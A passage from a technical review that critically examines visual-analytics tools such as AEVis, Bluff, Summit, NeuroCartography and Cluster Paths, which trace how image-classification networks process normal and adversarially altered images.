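The other photograph was of a cannon, which the network classified as a racket with a probability of 0.997. The wheel detector had missed the cannon's wheel, and the expert traced this to an earlier channel that had missed the wheel's shafts. He speculated that the noise had blurred the shafts' edges. Detectors for a racket's net and throat were responding to streaks on the ground and to the gun mount.

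### Whether these are root causes

Liu and colleagues identified the root cause of the panda's misclassification as a failure to detect its ears. Two years later, using the same photograph and network design, Cao and colleagues identified it as a failure to detect the outline of an ear, in an earlier layer. The later account may be more complete, but the identified cause changed because the new tool could trace further back. An attack changes the pixels, so there is always some earlier difference to find, and researchers need a better reason to call one of these differences the root cause than that their tracing stopped there.

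The repeated traces to the boundary detector are also weaker evidence than they seem. Pandas are black and white, so a detector of black-and-white boundaries probably supports most of the later panda features. It would therefore often rank highest whether or not its failure caused the mistake.

Neither paper reports an intervention on the channels the expert blamed. The searches scale channels down to find which ones preserve an activation or a prediction, but they don't test whether repairing the boundary detector would undo the attack. A direct test would run the altered panda image through the network with the boundary detector's activations copied from the normal image. If the answer changed back to "panda", that channel's failure would have been necessary for the attack to work. If it stayed "guenon", the other changes would have been enough to cause the mistake.

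The reverse test would show whether the failure is enough to cause the misclassification. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) describes a suitable method, Adversarial Intervention. It runs a clean image through the network, replaces a chosen number of channels in one layer with those from the attacked copy, and measures how the output and the predicted class change. Applied to the AEVis example, this could show whether silencing the boundary detector alone makes the network classify a normal panda image as a monkey.

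Another case in the 2018 study is a reason to be cautious about such explanations. The other expert gave the same altered panda image to VGG-16, a network the attack had not been designed for, which classified it as "beagle" with a probability of 0.46. The overview showed no clear point where the paths merged, so he chose a layer from experience. There he found that the panda's black ear had activated a detector for beagles' black noses. The proposed explanations are therefore that ResNet-101 missed an ear and that VGG-16 mistook an ear for a nose. Both could be true, since the networks are different, but an expert who already knows the wrong answer can usually find some part of a photograph that resembles it. A defence built on either explanation would have been some evidence for it, but both papers leave that to future work.

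### How often the paths diverge and merge

Cao and colleagues' quantitative test has the same gap, because it only counts how often the extracted paths show the expected pattern, in which the altered image's path moves steadily away from the original's over the last eight layers. They altered ten images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and compared each misclassified copy with 20 normal images of the wrongly predicted class.

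The top-K score is the average number of patterns among the K target images with the most similar paths. Dividing it by K gives the rate per target, which makes the results easier to compare:

| Targets counted | AEVis, score | AEVis, per target | Control gates, score | Control gates, per target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.042 | 4.2% | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.123 | 4.1% | 0.064 | 2.1% |
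| 5 | 0.209 | 4.2% | 0.123 | 2.5% |

AEVis finds the pattern more often than the roughly 0.4 per cent of cases expected if each of the eight steps were a coin toss. But its advantage over the gates shrinks from almost four times to 1.7 times as more targets are counted. The score of 0.209 means that at most about 21 per cent of the altered images show the pattern with any of their five closest targets, so the tidy river in the panda example is unusual by this strict test.

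In a separate test on ten classes, the top-5 score ranged from 0.133 for jeeps to 0.647 for pizzas. Cao and colleagues write that their method did better on all ten, although the top-1 scores for snakes are tied at 0.025.

### A sudden break or a gradual drift

The first expert's question about diverging points remains open. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* supports the gradual view. This 2024 study compared an original CIFAR image, its altered copy and an image of the wrongly predicted class, and found that the copy's pathway gradually left the first and approached the last. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that the effects of an attack can instead be concentrated in a few steps between layers. It measures how much each layer amplifies the difference between an image *x* and its altered copy *x′*:

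$$\frac{\lVert z_{k+1}(x')-z_{k+1}(x)\rVert}{\lVert z_k(x')-z_k(x)\rVert}$$

where $z_k$ holds the activations of layer *k*. A value above 1 means the difference grew. These findings needn't conflict, since the measures differ, and the dots for the panda showed a sharp drop followed by a slide.

The 2025 work also makes the same measurement for harmless changes to the image, and treats a layer's amplification as unusual only if it exceeds what those changes produce. The AEVis case studies lack this control. Without it, a drop in similarity at one layer could be a property of the layer and have little to do with the attack.

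### Bluff: many images and several strengths

AEVis compares small sets of images. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) summarises over 900 adversarial images for a single class and lets users compare weak and strong attacks. *Massif* (2020) was their earlier tool for interpreting attacks.

Bluff shows Inception V1 under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the pixels in repeated small steps while keeping the total change below a limit, the attack strength. The attacks in Bluff are targeted, with strengths of up to 0.5. By "neuron", Das and colleagues mean a channel. They define the importance of channel *k* over a set of images, and the influence of an earlier channel *c* on it, as

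$$m_k=\operatorname*{median}_i\,\max_{x,y}a_k^{(i)}(x,y),\qquad I_{c\to k}=\operatorname*{median}_i\,\max_{x,y}\big(w_{k,c}*a_c^{(i)}\big)(x,y)$$

where *i* runs over the images and the star means sliding the filter's weights for channel *c* over that channel's map. In each layer, Bluff keeps the ten most important channels for normal images of the original class, ten for the target class, and five for successfully attacked images at each strength. Green channels are important only for the original class, blue only for the target, orange for both, and red only for the attacked images. The thickness of a line shows influence. Users can also highlight the channels that an attack "excites" or "inhibits" most, meaning those whose importance rises or falls.

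These choices make the method fast but discard a lot of information. A channel that is active on 49 per cent of the images can have a median activation of zero. Taking the largest value of each connection favours positive signals, so a channel that suppresses another through negative weights may have no visible line to it. The method also measures importance by activation alone, which the AEVis team rejected because it ranked a ball detector first for a sheepdog.

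In one example, PGD made the network classify images of diamondback snakes as vine snakes. Bluff highlighted in red channels that detect blue things, such as blue birds, which was surprising because vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues interpret these channels as the attack's detour to the detectors for green leaves and green bumps. They suggest that blocking such detours might be a defence, but don't report trying it.

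Their most striking result is the number of red channels at two strengths:

| Original class → target class | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamondback → vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance → street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Panda → armadillo | 29 | 8 |

For the snakes, the attack strengths were 0.1 and 0.5. Das and colleagues conclude that weak attacks rely on many unrelated features, such as spider legs and car hoods, and call this "death by a thousand cuts".

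There are at least two other explanations. Bluff keeps the same number of channels for each strength, so if a stronger attack imitates the target class better, more blue channels are kept and fewer places are left for red ones. Also, only successful attacks count, and a weak attack probably succeeds mostly on images that were already easy to misclassify, so the two columns may describe different photographs. Using the same photographs at both strengths would rule out this second explanation. To find out whether the red channels matter at all, someone would have to delete them, and Das and colleagues list deleting neurons as a future feature of Bluff. They also planned user studies but had only informal feedback at the time.

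### Ranking the channels of the last layer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that path extraction is complicated and that its randomness can make the interpretations unstable. Their system drops the path and examines only the last convolutional layer. It therefore can't show where two paths part, but the computation after this layer is simple enough to follow exactly. Pooling reduces each channel to one number $h_k$, and the logit of class *c* is

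$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{c,k}\,h_k$$

so each channel's contribution to a logit is its activation times its weight. No approximation is necessary.

The system plots these contributions as one curve for the normal image and another for the altered one. It draws a band around each curve to show the confidence interval for the corresponding class. Li and colleagues rank the channels by the gap between the two bands, which is zero where the bands overlap. If a channel contributes between 0.8 and 1.0 for planes and between 0.1 and 0.3 for cars, the gap is 0.5.

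They found this ranking more stable than one based on the two curves, but it seems to measure how planes differ from cars rather than how much this attack changed this plane, because the bands represent classes. Each class also has its own weights, so a channel could have a large gap even if its activation is the same for both. For example, a channel with an activation of 2 on both classes would contribute 1.0 to "plane" with a weight of 0.5, and −0.2 to "car" with a weight of −0.1.

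The other ranking starts from the image. The program replaces one small region of the normal image with the same region of the altered one and records how the class probabilities change. Repeating this across the image gives a map of vulnerable regions. The program then ranks channels by how much the area each one responds to overlaps with these regions. The replacements directly test how each region affects the class probabilities, but a channel can respond to a vulnerable region without contributing to the mistake.

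Li and colleagues used PGD to attack a ResNet-18 that classified 8,200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the attack changed the prediction for all 8,200. When it changed the prediction from plane to car, channel 476, which had responded to the planes' wheels, stopped responding, and channel 214 began to respond to the wheels instead. When it changed the prediction from car to plane, the two channels swapped roles. Testing both directions makes the finding more convincing than a single example would. However, both channels were at the extremes of the class ranking, and any successful attack has to shift the contributions from one class towards the other.

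Li and colleagues' account of channel 403 is less convincing. The channel responded to the face in images of cats, but to the feet after the attack made the network classify the cats as dogs. They take this shift as a reason for the mistake, but they chose the channel partly because its contribution had hardly changed. Pooling discards position, so moving the response from face to feet can't change any logit if the pooled value stays the same.

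The system arranges all 512 channels by the areas they respond to in a dendrogram, a tree in which similar channels share a low branch. For one image of a plane, a branch of 95 channels responded to nothing, one of 28 to the body and wheels, and one of 17 to the sky. One of the two experts who reviewed the system thought it could help find "dead" channels to remove. But a channel that doesn't respond to a plane may be essential for recognising a cat, so finding dead channels would require many more images.

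Neither reviewer was a co-author, but Li and colleagues guided both through their own examples in sessions of about 90 minutes. One reviewer wanted to retrain the network with the wheels masked, so that it would have to learn other features of cars. The other suggested pasting a car's wheels onto a plane to see how the network would respond. Either experiment would test the wheel explanation directly, but Li and colleagues report them only as ideas.

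## 2019 to 2024: summarising a whole class in one graph

An ImageNet class averages about 1,200 training photographs, and the path for any one of them may be unusual. AEVis, for instance, found the channel for a panda's black-and-white body only when the set included photographs of whole pandas. Bluff summarised hundreds of attacked images of one class at a time, and other systems do the same for ordinary photographs of all 1,000 classes. A summary of so many images may no longer show which activations occurred on the same photograph.

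### Activation atlases

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped one layer of Inception V1 at a time. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and picked one random position in each, away from the edges. The activations of all the layer's channels at that position form a list of perhaps 512 numbers. A program called UMAP arranged the million lists on a plane, with similar lists close together. Carter and colleagues then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the lists in each cell and synthesised an image for each average.

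The atlas of a middle layer moves from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and water. To label a cell, the program estimates how much the cell's activations support each class, using activation times gradient as in the first AEVis. The estimate works best in the last layer before the logits, where the logits are a linear function of the activations.

Filtering a middle layer's atlas for "fireboat" leaves windows, cranes and water. The atlas can't show whether the network adds the three together, because it takes only one position from each photograph, so the windows, cranes and water all come from different images. It also can't show paths, since similar features land in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers.

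Carter and colleagues tested what they saw in an atlas. One region that supported "great white shark" looked like a shark's teeth and gums, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the network assigned the intended class to about two in five. With the best corner and size for each patch, this rose to about one in two. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, in case covering part of the photograph was enough to change the answer. This is better evidence than the AEVis case studies provide, because the researchers used the atlas to predict a mistake and then produced it, but they say that many pairs of classes yield no such patch.

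Atlases of two different networks are also hard to compare. *CAN* (2024) addresses this by aligning the neurons of different networks according to the concepts they respond to.

### How Summit builds a class graph

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, draw the connections that an atlas lacks. They build an "attribution graph" for each class, whose vertices are channels (which they also call neurons) and whose edges join channels in adjacent layers. The program works as follows:

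1. Run every image of the class through the network and take the largest value in each channel's map.
2. For each image and layer, divide these values by their total to give each channel a share. Record the channels with the largest shares until the shares add up to 3 per cent.
3. For each channel, count the images that led the program to record it.
4. For each image and each channel, record the five channels in the layer below that influence it most. Count the images for each such pair.
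5. Combine all the counts into one graph of the network, score every channel, and keep the best in each layer.

The 3 per cent rule lets the number of recorded channels vary between images. If 500 channels are equally active, each has a share of 0.2 per cent, and it takes fifteen to reach the threshold. If the top four have shares of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 per cent, those four are enough. The printed formula instead stops before the total passes 3 per cent, so taken literally, it would record nothing for an image whose strongest channel had a share of 4 per cent.

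For step 4, Summit measures influence on each image in the same way as Bluff, so it also favours excitation over inhibition.

Every upper channel gains five incoming edges per image, even if it is inactive on that image. In a class of 1,200 images, a channel's incoming edge counts therefore add up to 6,000, however often the channel is active. The counts rank a channel's inputs against each other but don't measure how strongly any of them drives it.

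Step 5 uses Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine someone wandering through the graph. At each step they either follow an edge, choosing heavier edges more often, or jump to a channel, choosing those with high counts from step 3 more often. A channel's score is the share of time they spend there:

$$r_v=(1-d)\,p_v+d\sum_u\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_t w_{ut}}\,r_u$$

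Here *d* is the probability of following an edge, $p_v$ is the probability that a jump leads to channel *v*, and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge from *u* to *v*. Hohman and colleagues scale the counts so that the largest in each layer is 1. After 100 rounds, the program keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer until their scores add up to 7.5 per cent of the layer's total. A channel can be kept because it is often active or because it has strong links to other high-scoring channels.

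Hohman and colleagues applied this to the nine main layers of Inception V1, with 1.2 million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes. Processing all the classes took less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors, and a single class takes a few minutes on one processor. The drawing shows each channel as a synthesised feature image. Channels with higher counts have larger images, and edges with higher counts have thicker lines.

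### Hands, fish and picture frames

The best-known result is the graph for the tench, whose early layers contain no detectors for fish or water but many for fingers, hands and people. Fish and scales first appear in a middle layer, where the detectors respond only to the body of the fish, not its eyes, face or fins. Hohman and colleagues found that most of the training photographs show a person holding the fish, and concluded that the network uses people detectors to recognise tench.

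Hand detectors would probably be active on these photographs even if the final layers ignored the detectors' output, so the graph alone doesn't establish that conclusion.

Lionfish are a natural comparison because people avoid holding them, as their spines are venomous. The lionfish graph has no people detectors and instead contains detectors for textures such as stripes and quills. But lionfish photographs presumably show few people, so the graph would lack people detectors whether or not the network uses hands as evidence for tench. Covering the hands in tench photographs, or removing the hand channels, would help show whether it does, but Hohman and colleagues report neither test. They did find an oddity in the training data that someone studying single predictions could easily miss.

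A channel can also have a high count without being specific to a class. Five channels in the two earliest layers were strongly active on every class, and one of them responded to the frame of the image. Hohman and colleagues excluded all five and rebuilt every graph. Blocks divides a neuron's response to a group by its response to other images, which would have given such channels a low score. Summit makes no such comparison, so less extreme cases may remain, such as a grass detector that is active for dozens of animal classes.

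The channel counts can also be used to compare classes. In the early layers, the classes most like "horsecart" are machines such as harvesters and snowploughs. In the middle layers they are bison, wild boar and oxen, and in the final layers they are machines again. Black bears and brown bears share many channels in a middle layer but diverge in later layers, where separate channels respond to black and brown fur. Hohman and colleagues showed Summit to researchers in industry and government, and planned long-term studies of its use but had not yet done them.

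### A path that no image follows

Summit counts channels and edges separately, and this can produce a misleading graph. Suppose a class has 1,000 photographs, half from the side and half from the front. Side views activate channel A at 10 and leave C at 0, and front views do the reverse. In the next layer, B responds mainly to A, and D mainly to C:

$$B=\max(0,\;A+0.1\,C-5),\qquad D=\max(0,\;0.1\,A+C-5)$$

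B is 5 and D is 0 on a side view, and the values swap on a front view. Half the photographs therefore use A then B, half use C then D, and none uses all four channels.

To keep the example small, the program here records only the strongest input to each channel instead of the five strongest. On a side view, A is the strongest input to B, contributing 10. A contributes only 1 to D, but it is still the strongest input because C contributes nothing. The program therefore records an edge from A to D, even though D is inactive.

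| Recorded item | Side views | Front views | Whole class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channels A and B | 500 each | 0 | 500 each |
| Channels C and D | 0 | 500 each | 500 each |
| Edges A → B and A → D | 500 each | 0 | 500 each |
| Edges C → D and C → B | 0 | 500 each | 500 each |

The class graph shows four channels of equal size and four lines of equal thickness, as if the network combined A and C to produce both B and D. PageRank can't separate the two routes because the counts are symmetrical.

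The reverse mistake is also possible. In another class, half the photographs might activate A and C together at 10, while the rest activate only other channels. A is then always the strongest input to B, and C is always the strongest input to D, so the graph shows two separate strands even though every photograph that uses one also uses the other.

Real classes contain such mixtures. For example, Wang and colleagues' control gates separated side views from anglers among the tench photographs. Summit pools both kinds of photograph into one graph.

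High counts reduce the problem. If 900 of 1,000 photographs use one channel and 900 use another, at least 800 must use both. If each count is 500, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 500. The guaranteed overlap also shrinks as the path gets longer. With five channels that each have a count of 900, as few as 500 photographs might use all five.

In Inception V1, some routes between the main layers pass through an inner layer. Summit merges the two steps of such a route into one edge and gives it the smaller of their two counts. That is the largest number of photographs that could have used both steps, but the true number might be zero. Finding it would require checking each photograph for both steps.

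### Grouping channels by concept

Several channels in Inception V1 respond to dog faces, so a graph with one node per channel can show the same concept many times. In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021), who also call channels neurons, group such channels within each layer. They compare which photographs, and which places in them, activate each channel, whereas CNNVis grouped channels by their average activation on each class.

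The program finds the 200 photographs, out of 1.2 million, that activate each channel most. The similarity *s* of two channels is the Jaccard coefficient of their sets of photographs. Comparing every pair of channels would be slow, so the program uses a shortcut called min-hashing. It shuffles the numbering of the photographs and notes the lowest new number in each channel's set. Two channels get the same number with probability *s*. After 6,000 shuffles, arranged in 2,000 bands of three, the program puts two channels in the same provisional group if all three numbers match in at least one band. The probability of this is

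$$P=1-(1-s^3)^{2000}$$

This test is lenient. Two channels that share about 36 of their 200 photographs have a similarity of 0.1 and an 86 per cent chance of a match. With 19 shared photographs, the chance is 22 per cent. Even so, both overlaps are far larger than two random sets would have.

Car and road detectors may pass this test because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The program therefore takes up to 100 photographs from each provisional group and compares where in the image each channel is active. It uses the same hashing method with 20 bands of 15, which is much stricter. On a given photograph, two channels whose active areas have a Jaccard coefficient of 0.9 match 99 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 they match less than 0.1 per cent of the time. However, a match on one photograph is enough to join two channels, so they would probably end up in the same group even if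 they differed on the other 99.

Since the groups never cross layers, *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes the resulting concepts as layer-dependent. Park and colleagues add a map that covers all layers at once. Each channel *i* gets a vector $V_i$, and the program adjusts the vectors to minimise

$$J=\sum_{(i,j)\in D}\Big[-\log\sigma(V_i\cdot V_j)-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\big(1-\sigma(V_i\cdot V_m)\big)\big(1-\sigma(V_j\cdot V_m)\big)\Big]$$

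where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The set *D* holds sampled pairs of channels that have a top photograph in common, and the program pulls their vectors together. For each pair it also picks *M* = 10 random channels and pushes them away. UMAP then flattens the vectors to a plane.

Channels that detect dog faces and dog tails are close together on this map, since dogs usually have both, but this doesn't mean that one channel feeds into the other. A few channels that lie far from everything else turned out to detect watermarks, which can appear on a photograph of anything.

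For each class, NeuroCartography draws a graph of channel groups using counts much like Summit's. It scores each group by averaging the counts of up to ten of its channels, and each line between two groups by averaging the influence between their channels. Grouping makes the graph more compact but doesn't solve the problem of separate counts. Two photographs may now also use different channels of the same group.

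Users can also start a "concept cascade", in which the program sets every value in a group's maps to 1, with no input image, and runs the later layers. Doing this to a "dog face" group in a middle layer activated "furry dog face" groups in later layers. Unlike counting, the cascade intervenes on the network, but no photo would produce a map of identical ones with nothing else active. The cascade therefore shows what the weights can transmit rather than what happens when the network processes a photo of a dog.

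### Whether people recognise the groups

Park and colleagues tested the groups on 244 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each question showed image patches for six channels. Usually five channels came from one group and the sixth came from elsewhere in the network, but sometimes all six were random. The workers had to select the patches that belonged together, if any did, and give them a short label. Of the 99 sets, 43 per cent came from NeuroCartography, 43 per cent from groups picked by hand and 14 per cent from random selection. The workers made 3,374 judgements.

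| Measure | NeuroCartography | Picked by hand | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positives | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 6.1% ± 1.2 | 30.6% ± 3.1 (random sets) |
| AUC for group membership | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| Similarity of labels | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.301 ± 0.003 (different sets) |

A false positive means selecting a patch that doesn't belong. The AUC uses the share of workers who included each channel. A language model measured how similar the workers' labels were in meaning. The automatic groups did much better than the baselines, but workers mistook intruders for members about twice as often in these as in the hand-picked groups. The 30.6 per cent for random sets is a warning that people readily see patterns in unrelated patches.

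Two features of the design probably made the task easier. The members of a group all come from one layer, but the intruder could come from any layer, so a worker might spot a simple texture among five dog faces without judging the concept. The program also groups channels partly by the top photographs they share, and the patches show what activates each channel most, so some patches in a set may be crops of the same photograph.

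More importantly, the workers judged whether the patches looked alike, which doesn't show that the network uses the channels in the same way. Park and colleagues suggest that future work could test whether the grouped channels are redundant by removing channels and tracking accuracy. They also acknowledge that NeuroCartography can't split a polysemantic channel, such as the one for cat faces and car fronts, between the groups it belongs to.

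### Measuring the clutter

Grouping makes a drawing simpler. In *Visual Analytics in Explaining Neural Networks with Neuron Clustering*, Alicioglu and Sun (2024) clustered a network's hidden neurons by activation and reported 54 per cent less visual clutter among the neurons and 88.7 per cent less among the connections. Their case study used a table of healthcare data, so it doesn't show how well the design would handle channels and images.

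Much of the larger figure follows from arithmetic. The number of lines between two fully connected layers depends on the product of their sizes, so if each layer shrinks by 54 per cent, the number of lines falls by about 79 per cent. Neither figure measures whether the remaining picture is accurate, since merging neurons at random would remove just as many lines.

The right number of clusters is also uncertain. In the first hidden layer, Alicioglu and Sun got five clusters from K-means, six from MeanShift and four from hierarchical clustering. The silhouette score, which compares a neuron's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, was 0.632 for the five clusters and 0.630 for the four. Another standard measure, the Davies-Bouldin score, was best for the six.

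### Getting back to single images

A user who suspects a class graph mixes several paths needs to look at individual images. ActiVis makes this easy by showing single examples and subset averages as rows in the same table, but it does not draw paths. AEVis draws paths for single images and small sets, but does not summarise the whole class.

In Summit, hovering over a channel brings up the ten image patches from the entire dataset that activate it most. NeuroCartography similarly shows example patches for the channels in a group. These patches help explain what a channel responds to, but they needn't come from the class in the graph, and they don't show which other channels were active on the same photograph.

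Hohman and colleagues point out that Summit's method also works on a single image. Someone could therefore build a separate graph for each of a few dozen tench photographs and count how many contain both the hand channels and the fish channels that appear together in the class graph.

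## 2020 to 2025: following groups of images from layer to layer

Summit builds its class graphs by counting channels one at a time, so a graph can join channels that were never active on the same image. Grouping images instead of channels avoids this. At each layer, a program clusters images with similar activations, and an image's path is the sequence of clusters it falls into. Each path therefore comes from at least one real image. The drawback is that the paths contain only groups of images, not channels or connections.

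### Six images and three layers

Suppose a network has three layers that each produce a single number per image, and it processes three images of cats and three of dogs. A real layer produces hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the procedure is the same. In each layer, K-means divides the images into two clusters, A for low numbers and B for high ones. The last column shows the paths if layer 2 has three clusters, A, B and C.

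| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Path, two clusters per layer | Path, three clusters in layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A → A → A | A → A → A |
| Cat 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | B → A → A | B → A → A |
| Cat 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | B → A → A | B → B → A |
| Dog 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | A → A → B | A → B → B |
| Dog 2 | 3 | 11 | 9 | A → B → B | A → C → B |
| Dog 3 | 6 | 12 | 10 | B → B → B | B → C → B |

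With two clusters per layer, cats 2 and 3 share a path. Dog 1 is still grouped with the cats in layer 2, so the network seems to separate it from the cats one layer later than the other dogs. When the same activations are grouped into three clusters in layer 2, cats 2 and 3 separate there, and dog 1 is already in a different cluster from two of the cats.

Changing the number of clusters can also remove a split. The numbers in layer 1, 1 to 6, are evenly spaced, so they form no natural groups. K-means still splits them in half because it has to produce two clusters. With a single cluster in layer 1 and two in each later layer, all three cats share a path.

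### Halnaut and colleagues: flows of relevance

Halnaut, Giot and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Dive into Deep Neural Networks with Flows*, wanted to see which classes a network separates early and which it separates late. Their program works as follows:

1. Run the test images through the network and record every layer's activations.
2. Convert these into relevance scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and distributes it backwards through the weights, so that each neuron gets a share.
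3. In each layer, compute the cosine similarity of the scores for every pair of images.
4. Keep only the links between each image and its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is the number of images divided by the number of classes.
5. Find clusters by simulating a random walk along the links. Images among which the walk tends to stay form a cluster.
6. Draw each cluster as a box, sized by its number of images and coloured by their true classes. Join the boxes of successive layers with bands that represent the images they share.

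Two extra columns at the end group the images by predicted class and by true class. To reduce the number of crossing bands, the program orders the boxes with the barycentre heuristic, which is also used to reorder matrices.

Users don't have to choose the number of clusters, but step 4 probably favours clusters about the size of one class. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, each image keeps 1,000 neighbours, roughly the number of images in a class.

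Halnaut and colleagues first tried this on a version of LeNet that classified 98.5 per cent of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. The digits 1 and 7 formed their own clusters early. 0 and 6 separated at the second convolutional layer, but 4 and 9 separated only at the first fully connected layer. A few 5s stayed with the 3s.

These results are hard to interpret because the relevance scores depend on the output. If the network predicts "1" for one image and "7" for another, the program distributes different outputs backwards, so the scores in an early layer can differ even if the activations there are similar. An early split may therefore partly reflect what happens in later layers. Clustering the activations instead would avoid this, and the program accepts scores other than relevance.

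They also gave the digit network pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The program found 99 clusters in the four layers, compared with 37 for digits and 43 for a network trained on clothing. In this one case, the diagram looked very different for data the network hadn't learned.

The other network was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained for digits. Its first convolutional layers already separated most digits, and the grouping then alternately improved and worsened until the first fully connected layer. Halnaut and colleagues suggest that some layers in between do little for this task, but they don't report removing any. The analysis took about 26 hours on a cluster of 51 machines, mainly because step 3 compares every pair of images.

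The last layer's clusters also mixed images from different classes that the network went on to classify correctly. Halnaut and colleagues suggest that the network was nearly undecided about these images, but also call the clustering unsatisfactory. When a decision is close, two images can have very similar outputs by cosine similarity and still get different predictions. For example, outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

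### PathFinder: common and rare paths

İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*, cluster the activations directly with K-means. If $C_a^{\ell}$ is the set of images in cluster *a* of layer *ℓ*, the flow from there to cluster *b* of the next layer is the number of images the two clusters share:

$$F_{a,b}^{\ell,\ell+1}=\big|\,C_a^{\ell}\cap C_b^{\ell+1}\big|$$

They draw these counts as a Sankey diagram, in which each band's width is proportional to the count it represents. Wide bands show the usual "decision paths" and thin ones show possible outliers.

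Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and was 99.25 per cent accurate. They skipped the first layer because they expected it to contain only basic image filters, and used 30 clusters for the second layer and 15 for the third. Four clusters in the second layer each contained 22 to 27 per cent of the 0s, and all four led to the same cluster in the third. Together, these four paths covered 97.3 per cent of the 0s. The average image of each cluster showed a different style of writing.

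The four styles may reflect the position of the strokes more than anything the network has learned. K-means compares a convolutional layer's activations position by position, so a slanted 0 and an upright 0 are far apart simply because their strokes are in different places. Clustering the raw pixels would show whether the same four styles appear without a network.

Some of the outliers were images that the network classified as 0 but that fell into a third-layer cluster of mostly 6s. This path covered only 0.14 per cent of the class. İrsoy and Alpaydın show examples of such images but don't measure how often a rare path coincides with a mistake. An ordinary image near the boundary between two clusters can also end up on a rare path.

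For CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, İrsoy and Alpaydın used 100 and 20 clusters for the two layers because faces vary more than digits. They chose these numbers by judgement, and advise starting with too many clusters because too few would group different activations together. Most images labelled as having a hat passed through one cluster in the later layer, but came from several in the earlier layer, including one of faces turned slightly to the right, some with hats and some without. Images labelled "rosy cheeks" had two main clusters, which differed in hair colour.

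A Sankey diagram counts each step separately, as Summit does, so it doesn't fully show how the steps of each path connect. In the six-image example with two clusters per layer, cluster A of layer 2 receives two images from each cluster of layer 1. Three of these four images go on to the cat cluster and one goes to the dog cluster. The widths of the bands don't show which layer 1 cluster that one image came from. Colouring the bands by class helps here because only one of the four images is a dog, but it wouldn't help if all four were dogs. *LatentFlow* (2026), a system for networks that process molecules, shows the missing information by highlighting a molecule's whole path when the user points at it.

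### Cluster Paths and its four measures

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) build on PathFinder and add ways to measure how good the paths are. They run K-means on the training images' activations at selected layers and store the cluster centres. A new image gets the label of the nearest centre at each layer, and its path is the sequence of these labels. They hypothesise that if two images have the same path, the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts.

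Path complexity is the number of possible paths, where $K_l$ is the number of clusters in layer *l*. Path agreement compares the path $P_i$ of each image with the path $P_i'$ of an altered copy, by counting the layers *d* at which the labels differ:

$$\Omega=\prod_{l=1}^{L}K_l,\qquad \mathrm{PA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{d(P_i,P_i')}{L}\Big)$$

Weighted purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path. If $n_{\gamma,j}$ images of class *j* follow path *γ*, it simplifies to

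$$\mathrm{WP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\gamma}\max_j n_{\gamma,j}$$

To measure faithfulness, they train a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) to predict the network's answer from the path alone. The score is the share of the network's answers that the forest reproduces.

In the six-image example, complexity is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and five of the eight possible paths occur. Purity is 1, the maximum. It is also 1 with three clusters in layer 2, but then every image has its own path, so the paths no longer group images. High purity is therefore informative only when there are many images per path.

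### A planted red patch

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether the paths reveal what a network relies on by training a small network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images with a misleading cue. In 90 per cent of cases, they added a red square to cats and a blue one to dogs. The network was right on 96.5 per cent of test images with the same cue, but on only 54 per cent when the colours were random, so it had learned the colours and very little about the animals.

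They then clustered the activations of 10,000 images in four layers, with two clusters in each of the first three and three in the last. Nearly all the images followed one of three paths:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

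The cats on the "dog" path and the dogs on the "cat" path are the best evidence that an image's path depends on the colour of its patch. Only two images on the "dog" path have a red patch, so at least 50 of its 52 cats have a blue one. Likewise, at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the "cat" path have a red patch.

Purity was 0.96 with the cue and 0.54 with random colours. These values are almost the same as the accuracy, so purity adds little to the test results. The paths are more useful for finding the cause, because someone who looks at the images on one path will immediately notice the blue squares. However, the images were easy to interpret here because the researchers had planted the cue.

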